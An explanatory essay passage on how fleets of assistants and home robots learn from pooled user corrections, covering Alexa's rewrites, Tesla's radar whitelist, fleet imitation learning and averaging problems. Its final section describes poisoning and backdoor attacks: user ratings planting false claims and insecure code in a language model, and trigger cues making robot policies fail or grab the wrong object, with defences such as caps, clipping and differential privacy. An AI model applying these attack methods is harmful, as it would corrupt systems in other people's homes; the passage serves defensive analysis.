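These papers describe an earlier generation of Alexa. Liu and colleagues' later overview reported that Amazon had combined the original chain with search and with a network that could compose rewrites nobody had said before. Over six weeks, the combined system rewrote 5.2% to 5.3% of all requests and reduced defects by about 18% among the requests it treated. On a sample of 20,000 requests, Amazon's automatic judge estimated a 19.8% reduction and human annotators estimated 17.1%, so the automatic figures may slightly overstate the improvement.

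Liu and colleagues also reported that about 93% of the feedback on failed exchanges was implicit, such as a rephrased request. Another 4.5% came in response to Alexa's questions, and only 2.5% consisted of unprompted explicit comments. A robot maker that relied only on explicit corrections would miss most of the available evidence, although an implicit correction may be harder for a robot to recognise than a repeated sentence.

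Amazon has since rebuilt the assistant around large language models, under the name Alexa+. The company says Alexa+ sends each request to the model best suited to the task, from a set that includes Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, says in an article that Alexa uses more than 70 models and that developers steer the system through training data, further training and reinforcement learning. TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* reports that Amazon collected feedback during nearly a year of early access before opening the service to everyone in the United States.

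These accounts don't establish whether any part of the rewrite table is still in use. But Amazon began moving towards changing the models themselves before Alexa+. Amazon Science's *Data-efficient continual learning in Alexa*, which covers work from 2022, notes that rewriting doesn't correct errors in the underlying models. Alexa could learn to replace "maj and dragons" and still mishear the next band with an unfamiliar name.

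### Tesla's map of harmless objects

Tesla proposed a different kind of entry in September 2016, when it decided to let radar trigger its cars' brakes without confirmation from the camera. Radar could cause false alarms. Metal reflects it strongly, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) quotes the company's explanation that the curved bottom of a discarded drinks can may look like a large obstacle. Overhead signs and bridges were even harder to handle. If the road rises or dips before one, the car appears to be heading straight for it, and satellite positioning doesn't measure height accurately enough to show whether the car will pass underneath.

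Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* set out how the fleet would solve this:

1. The cars note the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, but take no action.
2. Each car's computer works out when it would have braked, compares this with what the driver did, and uploads the result.
3. If several cars drive safely past an object, Tesla adds it to a "geocoded whitelist", a list of harmless objects and their locations.
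4. Once the data show that false braking would be rare, the cars begin to brake gently on radar alone. The force increases with the system's confidence, up to full braking at about 99.99% certainty of a collision.

A driver who passes under a bridge without slowing down unknowingly corrects a decision that the car never carried out, so nobody has to go through an emergency stop for the system to learn from it. Morris (2016), in *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing*, confirmed that the cars would at first only gather information for a central database and would not behave differently.

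Tesla's cars could record every pass, including those where the driver did nothing unusual, so the company would know how many drivers had encountered each object, which a log of complaints would not show. Tesla did not specify how many passes "several" meant, but a few can be enough for a bridge because its height is the same for every car. A few satisfied owners would be much weaker evidence of how a robot should fold towels.

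A list of things to ignore also removes a protection, as the request about the back door does. According to The Drive, the list had to help cars distinguish an overhead sign, which they can ignore, from a truck crossing the road. An entry tied to a location could be dangerous if a truck stopped under a cleared sign and the radar confused the two. This method would work even worse for the back door. Burglaries are so rare that a hundred nights without one would be little evidence that ignoring the door is safe, even though they would look like a hundred safe passes.

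### What happened when Tesla dropped radar

Tesla abandoned radar, the sensor the list depended on. Electrek reported Tesla's announcement that Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America would have no radar from May 2021. Other models and markets kept it for the time being, according to GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot*. Later that year, IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* described new driving software that relied on cameras alone.

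Tesla does not appear to have explained publicly what it did with the list. An instruction to ignore a radar echo is useless to a car without radar, so the entries could not carry over unchanged. Overpasses and manhole covers were still causing false radar readings, according to InsideEVs' coverage of a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. Karpathy's solution was to train networks on large and varied collections of video until they judged distance and speed better than radar did.

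Tesla kept using the silent comparison after it stopped using the list. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes how Tesla ran the new camera network in customers' cars without letting it control the cars, and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. More than 200 triggers flagged situations to examine, such as a disagreement between camera and radar or the entrance to a tunnel. Tesla repeated this process for seven rounds.

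The results of those comparisons now helped engineers choose which video to collect for training, instead of becoming entries on a map. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that the old radar sensors helped label the images. Radar could therefore still contribute to what the new network learned, but no one could look up what the network had learned about a particular bridge.

### What entries can and cannot express

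Amazon's annotators could judge thousands of rewrites one at a time because each was a pair of short phrases. A reviewer at a robot company could check household rules the same way. Anyone who reads "leave the back door unlocked at night" in a list of proposed entries can see that it doesn't belong in 10,000 homes. If the same rule were stored in a network's weights, the company might find it only when someone tested the robot at night.

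Entries can also be very narrow. Alexa's original table applied only when a phrase matched exactly, and Tesla's list applied to an object in one place. A maker could similarly limit the rule about milk dishes to homes that have asked for it. If the rule proves wrong, the maker can delete it without retraining anything. But deleting it doesn't clean up the records that robots made while it was active, and records like these made Alexa's assessments of its own rewrites inaccurate.

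A correction that relies on exact matching helps only people who phrase the request the same way. Fan and colleagues instead searched for similar requests, so that a lesson about "play the alphabet song" could also help someone who said "do alphabet song". But engineers could then no longer list in advance every phrase that a lesson would affect. Liu and colleagues noted that rewriting requests deals with failures "one utterance at a time". To prevent similar failures, Amazon also used customers' feedback to trace mistakes to components such as speech recognition and to supply training data for improving them.

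Both companies also had something easy to look up. Thousands of people say the same words to a voice assistant, and a bridge stays where it is. Objects vary more from kitchen to kitchen, so an entry for a home robot has to refer to a category such as "cast-iron pan", and the robot has to use its cameras to identify which objects belong in that category. Suppose one pan in ten is cast iron and the robot classifies pans correctly 90% of the time, whatever they are made of. Of every 100 pans, it will correctly wash nine by hand and needlessly hand-wash another nine, so half of its hand-washing will be a mistake even though the rule is sound.

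The rule also requires the robot to wash the pan by hand without specifying how. To clean the pan without scrubbing off the oil, the robot has to adjust its pressure from moment to moment as the food comes loose, and a table row can't describe that movement.

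## Training a shared policy on pooled corrections

An owner can show a robot how hard to scrub an iron pan by taking over its arm. To make robots in other homes scrub the same way, the maker has to train their shared policy on recordings of such interventions. A reviewer could read a correction stored as a table entry, but here the correction is a few seconds of movement in a collection from many homes, and the training method determines how much it affects the policy.

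### Learning from takeovers

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to imitate people, trains a network to copy recorded demonstrations, but small errors add up. A robot that slips on 1% of its steps finishes a 100-step task without a slip only 37% of the time. After a slip, it may be in a position that no demonstrator ever reached, such as with the sponge caught under the pan's handle, and the demonstrations don't show how to get out of it.

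Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The robot runs its current policy, and an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, including those caused by its own mistakes. The next round of training uses these examples together with all the earlier ones. In HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" version that Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the expert watches and takes control only when the robot is about to fail. Recordings of these interventions show how to recover from mistakes the policy actually makes.

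Training then reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the policy's actions are from the person's. A simple version is

*L*(θ) = average of ‖π_θ(*s*) − *a*‖² over all recorded pairs (*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the situation, including the camera images and the instruction, *a* is what the person did, and π_θ(*s*) is what a policy with weights θ would do. If the owner presses on the pan with 12 newtons where the policy would have used 20, that pair adds (12 − 20)² = 64 to the sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the average.

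Many newer policies generate a movement from random noise, so they need a different loss. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one second of movement by a two-armed robot is 30 steps of 16 numbers each. The software mixes the person's movement *A* with random noise ε to get (1 − α)*A* + αε, where α lies between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict ε − *A* from the mixture. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference a little at a time until a usable movement is left.

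The same researchers had the policy copy interventions only from successful attempts, and only stretches in which the person controlled the robot throughout. They skipped the start of each takeover, when people hesitate or jerk the controls. They also left the examples with the highest losses out of each training step, after finding that about 5% to 10% of examples had unusually high losses.

That last filter could be a problem in homes. The researchers caution that a high loss doesn't prove the person acted wrongly, and a rare practice is likely to have a high loss because the policy predicts it badly. If 2% of corrections come from kosher kitchens and have a high loss, the filter could discard most of them at every step.

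### One dataset, many robots

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended this kind of learning to many robots and several human supervisors. All the robots run the same policy. When a supervisor takes over any of them, the recording joins a common dataset *D*:

*D* ← *D* ∪ (new human actions from all robots)

The software then trains the shared policy on *D*, and every robot runs it. The method assumes that a correction made on one robot suits the others, so no step checks whether it does.

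Hoque and colleagues addressed the shortage of supervisors. Their software gives each robot a priority score and sends the next free person to the robot with the highest score. Their own ranking method puts stuck robots first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots that are likely to get stuck. They judged each method by the fleet's performance per unit of human time. In tests that included 100 simulated robots and four real arms pushing blocks with two remote supervisors, their method performed up to 8.8 times as well as the alternatives by this measure.

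Early in training, the method leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time producing useful recordings with the others. This is acceptable in a laboratory, but customers would be unhappy if, for example, a robot stopped in front of their fridge and no one moved it.

Sirius-Fleet, a 2024 system, handles many tasks with one policy. It decides when a robot needs a person by using a model that predicts what will happen next. As the robots improve, it adjusts its criteria and requests help less often. In both systems, software directs people to the robots where help seems most useful. Nobody directs owners this way, so their recordings would cover a different and less even set of mistakes.

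Fleet-DAgger also assumes that all the robots have the same reward function, so the same behavior counts as doing well for each of them, and that all the supervisors have the same policy, so they would make the same correction in the same situation. These assumptions are reasonable for two people pushing blocks, but neither holds for 10,000 owners putting away dishes.

### SOP's loop from upload to new weights

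In January 2026, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SOP*, described a system that runs this loop almost continuously on real robots. SOP stands for Scalable Online Post-training. It works with several learning methods, of which HG-DAgger gave the best results. The steps are:

1. **Start.** Every robot receives the same pretrained policy, a vision-language-action model that the researchers had already trained on about 160 hours of recordings of the tasks.
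2. **Act.** Each robot works with the latest policy it has. A person may take over when it fails or seems about to.
3. **Upload.** At the end of an attempt, the robot sends the whole recording to the cloud, including any takeover. The recording enters an *online buffer*, a growing store of fresh experience. A separate *offline buffer* holds older human demonstrations and doesn't change.
4. **Sample.** A central computer, the learner, draws a batch of examples from both buffers. Every task gets an equal share of the batch. Within a task, the share from the online buffer depends on recent losses, but always stays between 0.2 and 0.8.
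5. **Train.** The learner adjusts the parts of the network that handle vision and movement and leaves the language part alone.
6. **Release.** After every 25 training steps, the learner publishes new weights, a file of about 780 megabytes. Robots typically receive it within seconds to tens of seconds and load it between attempts, so that the policy doesn't change in the middle of a movement.

The published algorithm has no review step between upload and release. If an operator teaches the wrong thing, the recording can enter the next batch, and every robot may soon be running weights trained partly on it. Engineers standing beside ten robots can stop them, but a home robot's owner can't if the new weights arrive while they are asleep. This is one reason for a maker of home robots to accept a slower release.

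Ten robots worked on three kinds of task: restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. After three hours, success rates were between 94% and 98%. On restocking alone, one robot reached a success rate of 80.5% after three hours, while four robots reached 92.5%. The four robots reached 80% in 72 minutes, and the single robot took 174.

Interventions can improve a policy more than extra demonstrations do. For a policy pretrained on half of the researchers' data, 80 more hours of ordinary demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Takeovers happen at the mistakes a particular policy makes, which demonstrators can't foresee.

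Pan and colleagues don't say who scored the trials, but the criteria left little room for personal preference. The robot had to shelve the right item within a time limit, fold a T-shirt and put it on a stack within 500 seconds, or build a box within 300 seconds without a folding error. No owners took part. The researchers suggest that four robots did better than one partly because the policy overfitted less to "station-specific noise and idiosyncrasies". In a home, unlike a laboratory, those idiosyncrasies may be how the family wants things done.

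### One home's share of a training batch

SOP's sampling rule doesn't guarantee that one home in a fleet of 10,000 will have little effect. The following calculation applies the rule to an imagined fleet. It is not from the paper, which doesn't describe homes or any limit per robot.

Suppose the sampler distinguishes *M* tasks, a share *w* of each task's examples comes from the online buffer, and one home supplied a fraction *f* of that task's online recordings. If the sampler treats those recordings alike, the home's average share of a batch is

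share = (1 / *M*) × *w* × *f*

With four tasks, each gets a quarter of the batch. If only one owner has been correcting how the robot washes pans, all the online recordings for that task come from her home, so *f* = 1. Since *w* stays between 0.2 and 0.8, her home supplies between 5% and 20% of every training batch. The formula does not include the number of robots in the fleet or the number of recordings she has made. If she had made only three, the learner would use the same three repeatedly.

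| Who supplied the task's online recordings | One home's share of each batch |
|---|---|
| One home | 5% to 20% |
| One home with 50 recordings and 99 homes with one each | 1.7% to 6.7% for the first home |
| 100 homes equally | 0.05% to 0.2% |
| 2,500 homes equally | 0.002% to 0.008% |

This concentration was milder in the real experiment. Three of the ten robots folded laundry. If the sampler counted three tasks and those robots uploaded equally, each supplied between 2.2% and 8.9% of every batch. That did no harm because the operators all wanted the same result, a folded T-shirt.

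Where *w* falls within its range depends on the losses:

*w* = exp(*b* × online loss) / [exp(*b* × online loss) + exp(offline loss)]

The boost *b* is greater than 1 and favours fresh data. When both losses are close to zero, *w* is about one half, and the pan owner's share is about 12.5%. Her share reaches 20% when *b* times the online loss exceeds the offline loss by about 1.4. So if her corrections contradict the old demonstrations and the network has trouble fitting them, the sampler may draw on them more often. The filter in *Learning from Fleet Experience* does the opposite and drops the examples that fit worst. SOP's rule helps a policy learn something new quickly, and the filter protects it from odd data, but neither can distinguish a family's unusual but sensible habit from a mistake.

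A maker could limit the imbalance with a cap. Suppose no home may supply more than 5% of the examples that a task draws from its online buffer, and older demonstrations fill any gap. The pan owner's share then falls to between 0.25% and 1% of the batch. The cap has to override SOP's lower limit of 0.2, because the task would draw only 1% to 4% of its examples from fresh recordings. The cap has no effect once 20 or more homes contribute equally.

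The cap slows learning. If she is the first person to show the robot how to scrub without stripping the oil, the learner now draws on her demonstration a twentieth as often. This suggests a looser cap for motor skills, where one good example may be right for every home with the same kind of robot hand, and a tight one for anything that resembles a preference.

A cap also does little for minorities. If all 10,000 homes contributed equally, the 200 kosher homes would supply 2% of the online examples about dishes. None of them would come near the cap, and the other 98% of examples would still dominate training. A cap limits any one home's influence, but it can't make one policy suit homes that want different things. It is also cruder than the robust averaging methods that makers can use against hostile data.

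A correction's share of the training batch does not show how much it will change the robot's behaviour. After training on three recordings of a frying pan, the network might apply the correction only in kitchens that look like the one in the recordings, or it might apply it to every pan the fleet handles. The maker would have to test the new weights in other kitchens to know which had happened.

### Learning from outcomes as well as people

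HG-DAgger copies what people do, so it learns little from the robot's failures. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept SOP's loop between robots and learner but replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Sixteen robots shared one policy for eight tasks. Four were kinds of grocery restocking, and the others were longer jobs of three to five minutes: brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes.

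An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how well an attempt will go if the robot makes a given movement in a given situation. The learner then shifts the policy towards movements that the critic rates highly. Failed attempts are useful because the critic learns from them which movements to rate low.

Robots in different places produce very mixed results, and averaging them can hide a method that works well but rarely occurs. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict the full distribution of the critic's ratings for the actions tried in a situation. To estimate the situation's value, the software uses a fairly high point in that distribution, or a lower one when the distribution is wide and the estimate uncertain. On the long tasks, this raised the average score from 0.78, achieved with a single estimated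 value, to 0.91.

With this method, the software also stores a takeover as ordinary experience and rewards it according to how the attempt ended, so the policy doesn't copy a movement merely because a person made it. This helps protect against clumsy corrections. But suppose an owner takes over to put the milk jug on its own shelf, and the person labelling the attempts counts any shelf as a success. The reward would be 1 with or without her correction, so the critic would have no basis for scoring her shelf higher. Wang and colleagues list preferences among the new things robots will encounter in use, but their reward covers only whether the task succeeded.

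Over four hours, the fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of experience. The method's average score rose from 0.88, before the robots began learning on the job, to 0.95. A policy trained only on demonstrations scored 0.76, and HG-DAgger scored 0.85.

The paper reports the 0.95 as a 95% success rate, but the figure combines two measures. Restocking was pass or fail. For the long tasks, trained evaluators scored each step 1 if it went perfectly, 0.5 if it had a small flaw or needed one retry, and 0 if it failed. A robot that completes six of seven steps perfectly but fails the last by dropping the teapot scores 0.86. The people judging success used a fixed rubric and did not consider any owner's preferences.

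HG-DAgger's results on the long tasks suggest that human corrections don't always help much. The average score rose only from 0.68 to 0.73, and the score for brewing tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because people's corrections vary and so train the policy inconsistently, but they did not test this. Owners' corrections would probably vary more, because owners have less practice.

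The researchers also found that half of the recordings were available to the learner within 41 seconds, and half of the new policies reached a robot within 38 seconds. They acknowledge that the method doesn't explicitly model safety.

### Ninety-six robots and no new takeovers

Someone has to be watching a robot to take it over, and a maker can't hire a watcher for every home. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, from October 2026, proposes a method called Collective Experience Learning that needs no further takeovers once the policy is reasonably good. People still reset the scene and label each attempt as a success or a failure, but they no longer show the robot what to do.

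When an attempt fails, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds, ending about a third of a second before the attempt's recorded end. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, typically keeping the ten closest matches. The learner then trains on those stretches more often, but never copies the actions from the failure. For example, if one robot fumbles a charging cable, the policy trains more on what other robots did when they held the cable the same way and succeeded.

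The study's largest training fleet, out of five tasks, was for packing a phone, which meant putting a manual, cable, charger, case and phone into a box and closing it. With 96 robots, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. With 16 robots, success was 86.7%, and with eight it was lower than before fleet training began. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from variety among the robots and how much from the amount of data.

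The choice of what to practise mattered a great deal. With 16 robots, success was 64.2% when the researchers drew successful attempts at random instead of matching them to failures. Sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. The researchers suggest that very short intervals leave too little time to gather experience with each version. These step counts don't translate directly to SOP's 25, but the results are evidence that more frequent releases aren't always better.

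Much of the improvement still came from human corrections, which raised average success across the five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0% before the new stage took it to 97.3%. On the three harder tasks, however, training with interventions on a single robot could leave the policy worse than it had been with demonstrations alone. The researchers suspect that it had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Adding robots fixed this, but the gains then levelled off on two of the tasks and reversed on the third, possibly because the operators could not watch so many robots properly.

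A home robot taught only by its owner is in much the same position as that single robot. This supports pooling corrections for motor skills. It also means a maker shouldn't assume that an owner's well-meant demonstrations will improve even her own robot.

The robots in the training fleet were all the same model and stood at one site. Tests on two other robots show that the training carries over to machines with slightly different joints and cameras, but they don't cover unfamiliar kitchens. On-site operators labelled the training attempts using strict criteria for method as well as result. To fold a T-shirt successfully, the robot had to fold in one side, pull the shirt to the edge of the table, fold in the other side, and then fold up the bottom. Doing the steps in another order counted as a failure, so an owner who prefers a different order could correct the robot into doing what these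 criteria count as failure.

Using this method in homes would also strain internet connections. Each attempt at packing the phone produced 1.58 gigabytes of data, and each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, so each working robot generated roughly 53 megabits per second. The laboratory sent this over a dedicated line. Many households can't upload at that rate, so a maker would have to choose which recordings to collect. If it chose the ones with corrections, its data would again over-represent people who complain.

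Robots would also contribute uneven amounts of data. Even in the laboratory, each robot completed between 45 and 222 attempts in a day, because they worked at different speeds and sometimes broke down. The system let each robot upload whenever it was ready. In a reconstruction from the logs, waiting for one attempt from every robot before each update would have cut the number of attempts to a third. A fleet of home robots could hardly wait for every robot either, since some would be switched off for weeks. But a learner that takes data as it arrives will get the most data from the busiest homes, unless it also caps how much each home contributes.

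### When two good corrections make a bad one

Suppose that half of the owners keep sharp knives in a drawer 30 cm to the left of the sink, and the other half keep them 30 cm to the right. All of them correct their robots, and all the corrections are good. A policy that minimises the squared error has to find one position *x* that fits both groups:

average loss = ½(*x* + 30)² + ½(*x* − 30)² = *x*² + 900

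The loss is lowest at *x* = 0. If the robot always went left, it would be right in half the homes, but the average loss would be 1,800, twice as high as at the midpoint. Training therefore moves the policy towards letting go of the knife in front of the sink, which is wrong for everybody. If 80% of owners used the right-hand drawer, the loss would be lowest 18 cm to the right, still 12 cm short of the drawer.

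Averaging can be harmless. If one person scrubs with 11 newtons and another with 13, then 12 will probably clean the pan. It fails when people choose between separate alternatives and nothing in between works.

A policy can avoid the midpoint if it represents several good actions at once. Gaurav Datta, Ryan Hoque and colleagues did this in 2023 with Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning (IIFL), which they designed for supervisors who do the same task in different ways. It drops Fleet-DAgger's assumption that all supervisors share one policy. Its network gives each possible action in a situation a number called an energy, rather than outputting an action directly. The energy is low for actions that resemble what people did. With the knives, it would be low at both drawers and high in front of the sink, and the robot would look for an action with low energy.

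IIFL needs more computation than a policy that outputs an action directly. In simulation, it succeeded 2.8 times as often as the methods it was compared with, and in a block-pushing task with real robots, it achieved 4.5 times as much for the same human effort. Policies that generate movements from noise, like those in the 2026 fleet systems, can also represent several alternatives, because different noise can lead the robot to different drawers.

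A policy that reproduces the mixture in its data avoids dropping the knife on the floor, but it doesn't reliably put it in the drawer the owner wants. It would go left half the time and right half the time in every home. It would separate the milk dishes about 2% of the time, even in the 200 kosher homes. An operator would count either drawer as a success, but the owner would now have a robot that is unpredictable as well as wrong.

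To do better, the policy needs some information about which home it is in, which the cameras may provide. With enough examples from kosher kitchens, a network could learn to keep meat and dairy dishes apart when the cameras show two sinks or two colours of sponge. But kitchens with different rules often look the same, and then the information has to come from a stored household rule or local weights.

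The training data can help a maker tell the two kinds of disagreement apart if each recording keeps an identifier for its home. If the same owner sometimes chooses the left drawer and sometimes the right, either is probably fine. If each owner is consistent but the homes differ, the maker has found a preference, and it should keep the choice of drawer out of the shared policy but still pool the data on gripping a knife. Without the identifiers, both cases look like inconsistent corrections.

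### Crowd workers with 72 robots

The robots in these experiments mostly worked in laboratories with expert operators. OpenBot-Fleet, which Matthias Müller and colleagues described in 2024, operated in homes. The researchers gave crowd workers 72 cheap wheeled robots that used smartphones as cameras and computers. The workers drove the robots around, the robots uploaded the recordings, and a server could train a navigation policy on them and send it back to the fleet. In homes that had contributed no data, the learned policies succeeded more than 80% of the time.

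Compared with the laboratory studies, this is better evidence that recordings made by people outside a robotics team can improve other people's robots. It also supports collecting data from many homes, since a policy trained on dozens of floor plans is less likely to fail on a new one. But the skill of getting past a sofa hardly differs between families. The workers were collecting driving data and had little reason to teach a robot to stay out of the nursery during a nap or to use the back door when someone is working in the hall. If they had taught such preferences, a shared policy trained to imitate them might have avoided other people's nurseries and hallways too.

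## Guarding against mistaken and malicious corrections

A robot maker that collects corrections from 10,000 homes will collect some bad ones. Most will be honest mistakes and a few will be malicious, but a training loop like SOP's does little to distinguish the two.

### Mistakes, oddities, pranks and attacks

Bad corrections come in four kinds. In a *sincere mistake*, the person wants to help but has a fact wrong, as when an owner thinks an iron pan is stainless steel and tells the robot to put it in the dishwasher. A *sincere oddity* suits the home where it began but few others. A *prank* comes from someone who wants to see what the robot will do. In a *planned attack*, someone tries to change how robots behave in other people's homes, usually by *poisoning*, which means supplying training data or feedback meant to make a model behave badly.

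The request to leave the back door unlocked could be any of the four. Suppose four robots store the same record, in which an adult in the kitchen says at ten past nine, "Leave the back door unlocked at night."

| Kind | What the record leaves out | What that home's robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | The owner thinks the garden gate is locked, and it isn't | Tell her about the gate |
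| Sincere oddity | A carer arrives at six and has no key | Comply, with safeguards |
| Prank | A party guest thought it would be funny | Check with the owner |
| Planned attack | The speaker wants doors left open across the city | Refuse, and alert the maker |

Keeping this request local protects the other homes whatever the speaker's motive. But some unusual requests come from people whose needs the fleet ought to learn about, and a filter that discards whatever looks odd will discard those too.

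The timing of corrections gives some clues about the reasons for them. People often reverse a mistake once they see the result, while a family with an odd habit repeats it for months. A prank tends to happen once. In an attack on the whole fleet, several accounts may make similar requests in the same week. But a patient attacker can imitate a family with an odd habit for months, leaving records that look the same.

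The hardest mistakes to filter out are those that most owners share. Many people rinse raw chicken before cooking it, although food-safety agencies advise against this because the splashes spread bacteria. If 90 owners in 100 told their robots to rinse the chicken, the correction would pass a threshold of 0.8. A filter that looks for unusual corrections would not stop it either, because the owners who disagree with the majority are right in this case.

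### One user's ratings, everyone's model

The best evidence on how much harm one ordinary user can do comes from language models. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who could only type prompts and rate the replies. A later version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

In the main experiment, an attacker trying to plant a false claim about an imaginary animal supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The other 1,800 were ordinary feedback. When asked to choose between the truth and the planted answer, the model picked the planted answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% of the time after retraining, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a maker that relied on such a test would not have noticed the attack.

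Adding ordinary feedback helped little. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false version 34% of the time before any attack and 73% of the time with 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the hostile examples because most of it concerns other subjects. If the same is true of robots, positive feedback from thousands of owners about towel folding would not counter a bad lesson about doors.

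The results are much weaker when the model answers freely instead of choosing between two options. In free answers, the false claims had almost no effect in datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples were hostile. When half of 10,000 examples were hostile, the planted claim appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions with only 200 hostile examples. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new falsehood. This is a concern for home robots, which can already do unsafe things such as leaving a door unlocked.

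The study also has limits that matter for a fleet. The main model had about seven billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial systems. The researchers assembled the feedback log themselves and retrained the model on it, so the test didn't include whatever filters a company applies. One person rarely supplies a tenth of a company's feedback. With a common alternative training method that learns from pairs of replies, the planted answer appeared in only 11% of forced choices and 5% of free answers. The study shows that ratings alone can change a model for everyone, but it doesn't measure how often this would work against a real product.

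### Poisoned robot demonstrations

Experiments on robots have mostly tested *backdoors*. A policy with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular cue appears, such as a word or an object, and then does what the attacker wants.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested a backdoor on a real robot arm that picked up a toy brick and put it on a square. They trained a small vision-language-action model on 320 normal recordings and three poisoned ones. When the instruction included a made-up word that served as the cue, the robot failed all 90 attempts and moved to a fixed position instead. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as it had before the poisoning. A single poisoned recording was enough to cut success with the word to 6.7%. Poisoning explains only part of that drop, because the word also reduced an unpoisoned model's success to 27.8%. The test covered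 one task, one robot and one cue.

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a driving policy in a simulated car-racing game. The attack added a visual cue to the images in 2.31% of the training data but left the driver's actions unchanged, so a reviewer looking for bad driving would have found none. When the cue appeared, the poisoned policy chose to accelerate in about 96% of cases, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned policy. Its average score in normal driving was 839, against 841 without poisoning.

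An attacker can also make a robot complete a different task, which is harder than making it fail. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the cue could lead a robot to pick up a cup instead of the bowl it had been told to fetch. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack succeeded in 86.4% of simulated trials with one model and in 78.2% on average across four models. The first model still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks, compared with a published 97.6% for the unpoisoned version.

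An owner who can only correct a robot probably couldn't carry out the attack by Huang and colleagues, which requires control of the training process as well as the data. For comparison, they also tested two earlier attacks that left ordinary mixed training in place. At the same 1%, these succeeded in only 2.6% to 35.6% of trials, depending on the model and the tasks. Kalra and colleagues assumed full access to the dataset, and Bühler and Schutera rewrote recordings directly. An owner can't do either, but she decides what the robot sees and hears, and she can deliberately record a bad demonstration by taking over its arm. None of the three studies tested whether such a recording would get past a maker's filters and change the policy.

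In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) found that recordings that look safe can still produce dangerous training examples if a robot maker uses them to generate synthetic data. Their attacker needed inside knowledge of the video model that generated the data. The study's assumptions fit paid data suppliers better than robot owners, because a dishonest supplier could alter recordings before delivery.

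### Limits on what one home can contribute

The simplest protection is to limit how much any home can contribute. A cap on one home's share of a training batch does this, but the MIT and IBM results suggest that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. If the fleet uploads 100,000 corrections a month, a cap of 0.1% still allows 100 from one home, as many as it took to plant the financial news. A fixed limit, such as five corrections per home on any one subject, doesn't let one home contribute more as the fleet grows.

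The server should also count the training examples itself. In ordinary federated learning, each device reports how many examples it trained on, and the server weights its update by that number. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) points out that a participant can dominate the average by reporting a large number.

*Clipping* limits the size of each contribution. When a robot sends a set of weight changes *u*, the server measures its length ‖*u*‖ and, if that is greater than a limit *c*, multiplies *u* by *c*/‖*u*‖. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and the same direction. Clipping therefore keeps one home's update from overwhelming the others because of its size, but it doesn't change the direction in which that update pushes the model.

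Clipping works only when there are few attackers. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a network that recognises handwriting, with attackers that sent greatly enlarged updates. Clipping raised accuracy from 51.7% with no defence to 79.5% when 10% of the devices were hostile, but lowered it from 36.4% to 6.1% when 20% were hostile.

*Differential privacy* turns the limit on one person's influence into a guarantee. Its purpose is to stop anyone from working out whether a particular person's data went into a model. If *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ only in one home's contribution, a training method *M* satisfies the basic definition when, for every set of possible results *S*,

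Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Makers usually achieve it by clipping each home's contribution and adding enough random noise to hide what is left. Practical versions allow a very small chance of exceeding the bound. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the fleet has a 0.1% chance of learning to leave back doors unlocked without the attacker's home. Including that home can raise the chance to at most about 0.11%, whatever its owner does.

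The guarantee, like a cap, also limits the influence of users who have something useful to teach. The fleet learns a correction only if enough homes repeat it to stand out from the noise, so it can learn how to scrub an iron pan more easily than a rule that only 200 families follow.

### The median and the wheelchair user

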